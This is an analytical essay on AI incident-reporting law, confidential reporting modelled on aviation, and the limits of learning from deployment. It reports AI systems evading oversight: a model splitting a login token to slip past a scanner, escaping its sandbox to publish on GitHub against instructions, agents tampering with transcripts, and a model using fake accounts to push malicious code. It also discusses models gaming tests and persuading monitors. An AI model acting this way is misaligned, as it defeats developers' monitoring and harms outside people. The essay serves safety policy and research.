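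Some repetition is obvious without a formal study. Atherton's list includes at least nine court cases, dated from August 2024 to May 2026, with AI-related errors in legal documents, mostly invented or misquoted authorities. Judges had been punishing lawyers for such errors since 2023, and the punishments were widely publicized. Nine cases can't show whether the error has become rarer per document, but they suggest that publicity doesn't prevent it well, because every new user has to hear the warning. A developer could protect all users by having the software check each citation before showing it.

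### What the law requires

The legal duties cover far fewer events than the databases do.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No publication required |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No publication required |
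| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Yearly report by a state office |

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the full reporting rule for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and policing. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could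 affect a later search for the cause. Keeping an untouched copy of the faulty version would help the provider comply, and engineers need one anyway after a rollback.

This duty has very little practical effect yet. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* applies the Act in general from August 2, 2026. It doesn't postpone Article 73, but it does postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the article has hardly anything to cover. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for most listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

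The duty for the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under its third draft, companies would also report the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, which is close to what Ezell and colleagues recommend.

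California requires much less. Counsel Stack reproduces the four required items: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report could include all four without giving the model's version, the cause or the fix.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. GPT-4o's flattery, Claude's faulty servers and the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not qualify. The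 agents' tampering with their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth kind, but that is legally debatable.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as IRMI confirms. An earlier version covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did a billion dollars of damage, but the legislature replaced this with California's definition. The 72-hour deadline is less strict than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, which counts the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California counts from discovery, so a company that investigated for six weeks before determining that an incident had occurred could meet New York's deadline but miss California's by a month.

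Under these laws, no reports go directly to other developers. In California, the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and the copies given to legislators and the governor may omit trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). A developer might first learn of a rival's incident from an anonymised summary many months later.

### What aviation does differently

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions before they remove identifying details. They also warn whoever can deal with an urgent hazard, and add many of the reports to a public database. The FAA can't use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It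 also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

AI has no equivalent body that receives confidential reports without enforcing the rules, and no comparable protection from penalties. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely used system for recording near misses. This gap is serious because near misses are more common than disasters and people can discuss them before anyone is hurt.

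Anonymity would also be harder to arrange than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity. Models also change every few months, while an aircraft type stays in service for decades, so a lesson about one version can be out of date before anyone publishes it, though lessons about methods last longer. In 2026, agents reached real companies' systems during tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a confidential warning after the first case might have helped prevent later ones.

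Copying the aviation system wouldn't solve the counting problem. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often something happens.

### Liability, privacy and attackers

A frank report can help someone sue the company that wrote it. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant may still be able to use the facts in the report. New York's law gives people no right to sue over a breach of the Act itself, but this protects companies only a little because people can still sue under other laws. Ezell and colleagues expect this uncertainty to discourage thorough reporting. Aviation protects the report but not the conduct in a serious accident, which seems a good model. Full immunity would go too far, since a company that had caused harm could escape responsibility by reporting it.

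Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold the raw logs than to withhold the findings. The shop's customer might not want strangers to read her conversation, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered personal details from supposedly anonymised data. But the shop can publish the faulty prompt line, the model's version and its 50 invented test questions without revealing anything about her.

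Technical details can also help attackers. Once Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, publishing the exact email used in the attack would have been fairly safe for Copilot's users, but perhaps not for users of other assistants with the same weakness. Security researchers handle this by telling the affected companies privately and setting a date for publication, so that the companies have time to fix the flaw but can't keep it secret indefinitely. The same arrangement would suit a prompt that defeats several developers' safeguards. Companies have much less reason to delay a report about flattery, a lost memory or a misquoted refund policy, because it would help attackers very little and other developers could start testing at once.

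## The argument for learning by deployment and its limits

Some developers argue that releasing imperfect systems makes later ones safer, so holding a model back also carries safety risks. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, describes the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so the company argues that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had previously expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case developers would learn little from weaker systems and could only practise being cautious.

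The argument is strongest when comparing a release with the realistic alternative, which is usually releasing a more capable model later. If a developer withholds three models and releases the fourth, the public encounters every unsolved problem at once, in the most capable model. Earlier releases would have exposed many of the same problems while the models could do less damage. A chatbot that lies about a restaurant booking spoils a customer's evening, and its developer can work on the lying before a successor manages an airline's bookings.

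Real use is also too varied to simulate, and testers can't write prompts for uses that don't exist yet. OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o episode how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before.

People outside the company also learn from incidents, and legislators can discuss a real break-in more usefully than a hypothetical one. On September 30, 2026, eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such attacks. METR's president gave evidence, which METR published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

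Independent writers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They favour resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb failures nobody predicted, over trying to foresee every danger. Their argument depends on this slow pace, which gives people time to adapt.

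The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, considers OpenAI's document strong if one grants its assumptions, but he disagrees with several of them. The argument for learning by deployment needs at least five:

- Someone notices the failures.
- The people affected can bear them.
- Someone can undo the damage.
- Failures in one system teach something about the next.
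- Developers act on what they learn, even when it costs them.

### Failures that stay hidden

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a break-in that Anthropic didn't discover until August. In the meantime, the company published a report on the risks from Opus 4.6 that couldn't take the incident into account. A developer that learns from its failures seven months late will already have released other models.

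Failures can also go unnoticed in ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems as improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. A user may think a project is going well and discover only much later how little the system achieved. If that trend continues, people could notice a smaller share of failures even if the total number stays the same.

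The best reply is to monitor systems more closely. When OpenAI's long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, a scanner blocked it because it was using a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them as the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

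### Harm to people who never agreed to be testers

A volunteer who tries an unfinished product accepts some risk, but the woman who bought the sale boots had not, nor had the people who received the GPT-4o update. OpenAI released that update without announcing it, even though some testers were uneasy about it.

OpenAI's planned alpha phase for volunteers works well for users, but it does nothing for outsiders, whom an agent can reach even if they never use it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts during the UK institute's test to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, though nobody had asked the developer to take part.

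Smaller trials put fewer people at risk. For models too dangerous to release widely, OpenAI suggests testing them in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools and discoveries that the AI produced while keeping the AI itself inside the company. But these steps weaken one of the reasons for deployment. A few hundred employees use a model in far fewer ways than millions of customers do, so a smaller trial leaves more failures undiscovered until the eventual release.

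Even a small trial can have effects that nobody can reverse. In an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the barrier meant to keep it off the internet, and submitted its work to GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it. This leak was harmless and perhaps even useful, but closing the submission would have been just as late if the model had published customers' data or a working cyberattack.

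### Failures that allow no second attempt

People can learn from a deployment failure only if they survive it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity must align a dangerously capable system on the "first critical try", because a failure would kill everyone. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a similar fear inside a leading AI company, where a colleague of the researcher had already resigned over such concerns. OpenAI's list of possible harms ranges from an injury to one person to an irrecoverable loss for humanity.

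Small risks add up across releases. If each of 20 releases carried a 1% chance of an irrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one would be 18% (1 − 0.99^20). Better repairs after each ordinary failure might lower the risk of the next release, but they couldn't help after an irrecoverable one.

Defenders can answer that disasters usually have smaller precursors. The agents at Hugging Face did limited damage, and their attack was a warning about more capable systems. This is a good reason to study near misses, but it doesn't guarantee that a smaller version will precede every catastrophe, or that people will recognise it.

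A firmer answer is to set release conditions in advance and keep a model inside the company until it meets them. The dispute is then over who bears the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objects that the 2025 post subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Releasing unless there is proof of danger is reasonable when the possible harm is a misquoted refund policy, but the developer should have to show that the risk is low when nobody could repair the harm.

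Brundage also accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history. OpenAI's post attributes the company's early caution over GPT-2, a text generator whose full version it at first withheld for fear of misuse, to the older view. But OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version. This approach combined caution with learning from use, and developers can still do both.

### What one model can teach about the next

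OpenAI admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The same uncertainty appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which uses experience with earlier Anthropic models as one argument that current models have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning a lasting tendency to act against their developers' intentions. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

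Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, considers such jumps a serious possibility. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI might suddenly speed up its own development, and that this possibility makes it hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

Even continuous progress can be too fast for developers to learn from deployment in time. Suppose a developer releases a stronger model every three months but takes seven months to find a rare kind of failure. However smooth the progress, two newer models would be in use before anyone knew what had gone wrong with the first. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on progress being both continuous and slow relative to the time it takes to notice and repair failures.

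A more troubling possibility is that a model behaves well until misbehaving would achieve something. Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their tests and saw newer models behave better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized they were being tested. Better training would mean that Anthropic learned from a failure and applied the lesson to later models. But if the models recognized the tests, they could still misbehave when they believe the situation is real.

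Cotra similarly doubts the standard tests of alignment, because it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game them. Live use has an advantage because models rarely mistake ordinary conversations for tests. But ordinary conversations also offer few of the opportunities a deceptive model would wait for. A model might answer refund questions honestly for years and behave differently once it had control of its developer's computers. Developers can simulate such opportunities, but this works only if the model believes they are real.

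### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose none of these problems arises, and a developer only wants to show from experience that a severe failure happens less than once in a million tasks. By the rule of three, that takes about 3 million tasks without a failure for 95% confidence. A single failure raises the number of tasks needed to about 4.7 million.

A service with 10 million messages a day collects 3 million in about seven hours. The shoe shop's chatbot, with 2,000 conversations a day, would need more than four years. If its supplier replaced the model after six months, 360,000 conversations without a failure would support an upper limit of only one failure in 120,000.

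These figures hold only if monitoring detects every failure. If it detects one in ten, the developer needs 30 million tasks without a detected failure to support the same claim.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this problem for other software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The target for the most critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years, so no practical test could show that a system met it.

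They also worked out how far a clean record supports a prediction. Suppose a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer had no earlier opinion about its failure rate λ. The chance of such a run at any given rate is e^(−λt₀), so the observer should now weight the possible rates in that proportion. Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of surviving a further time t, over those weights gives

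P(no failure during t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one clean year, the chance of a second is therefore only one half. The same formula works approximately for large numbers of tasks. If a model completes 3 million tasks in a limited release without a severe failure and the public then gives it 300 million more, the chance that it completes them all without one is about 1% (3/303). An observer with other good evidence that the system is reliable can expect better odds, but mainly because of that evidence rather than the limited release.

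Both calculations also require the system and its use to stay the same. Suppose a model fails once in a million tasks, and an update has a 10% chance of raising the rate to one in 10,000. The expected failure rate after the update is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 per million,

or about eleven times the old rate. The developer doesn't have to begin again from nothing. About 30,000 clean tasks on the new version would rule out the larger fault with 95% confidence, but they would say little about new faults that are rarer than that.

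### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 15, 2026. METR reviewed that conclusion in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

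The reviewers agreed that the risk was low. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators near-employee access"; 春夏冬, 2026), it was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk.

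Part of the reviewers' objection concerned a test that Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The test missed some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and models later used such tactics in real incidents. Some of the incidents also fitted a type of hidden misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely to cause much harm. The reviewers also saw unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitors had responded, and based on these they considered the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that testers attack the whole monitoring system to find its gaps.

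If METR is right about why the risk was low, a record without catastrophes is very weak evidence about stronger models. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if it could. If the model isn't capable of causing one, its record will be clean whether or not it is trustworthy, so the estimate should stay at 20%. If an untrustworthy model would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe by now, the same clean record would lower the estimate to 11% (0.10/0.90). A clean record is therefore evidence about a model's intentions only if the model could have caused a catastrophe, so collecting that evidence means risking one.

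Live use can still provide good evidence of what a model is unable to do. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) found the company's evidence inadequate to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in a dangerous way. It accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release. That reasoning is sound for Opus 4.6, but it doesn't apply to a more capable model.

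The margin may already be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### Commercial pressure and who may say stop

The last assumption is that companies act on bad news. OpenAI's handling of its long-running model is the best evidence that they can. The company built tests from the failures and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

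The company published this account on July 20, 2026, one day after its own alert about the Hugging Face break-in. Its monitoring did not yet cover the tests in which the break-in began, so the company had applied the lesson in only part of its work.

Acting on a lesson is harder when it delays a profitable release. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticises Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says the change was necessary for flexibility. Amodei points to costly safety decisions, including strong biological safeguards and the delay of Mythos. More broadly, he argues that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively when it is among the leaders.

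That argument has some force, since a company with no competitive models has little influence on how others build theirs. But the same argument also gives the company a reason to release whenever a rival does. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some training to improve safety after the recent incidents, which is evidence of restraint. She still thinks the industry will probably need standards that apply to every developer, because a company that stops alone can lose its place to a competitor.

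Outside evaluators can make it harder to ignore bad news in the meantime. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk team, an arrangement it compares to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The company can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories. METR may say publicly what access it received. Unlike bank examiners, who have a regulator behind them, the METR team has no power to stop a release.
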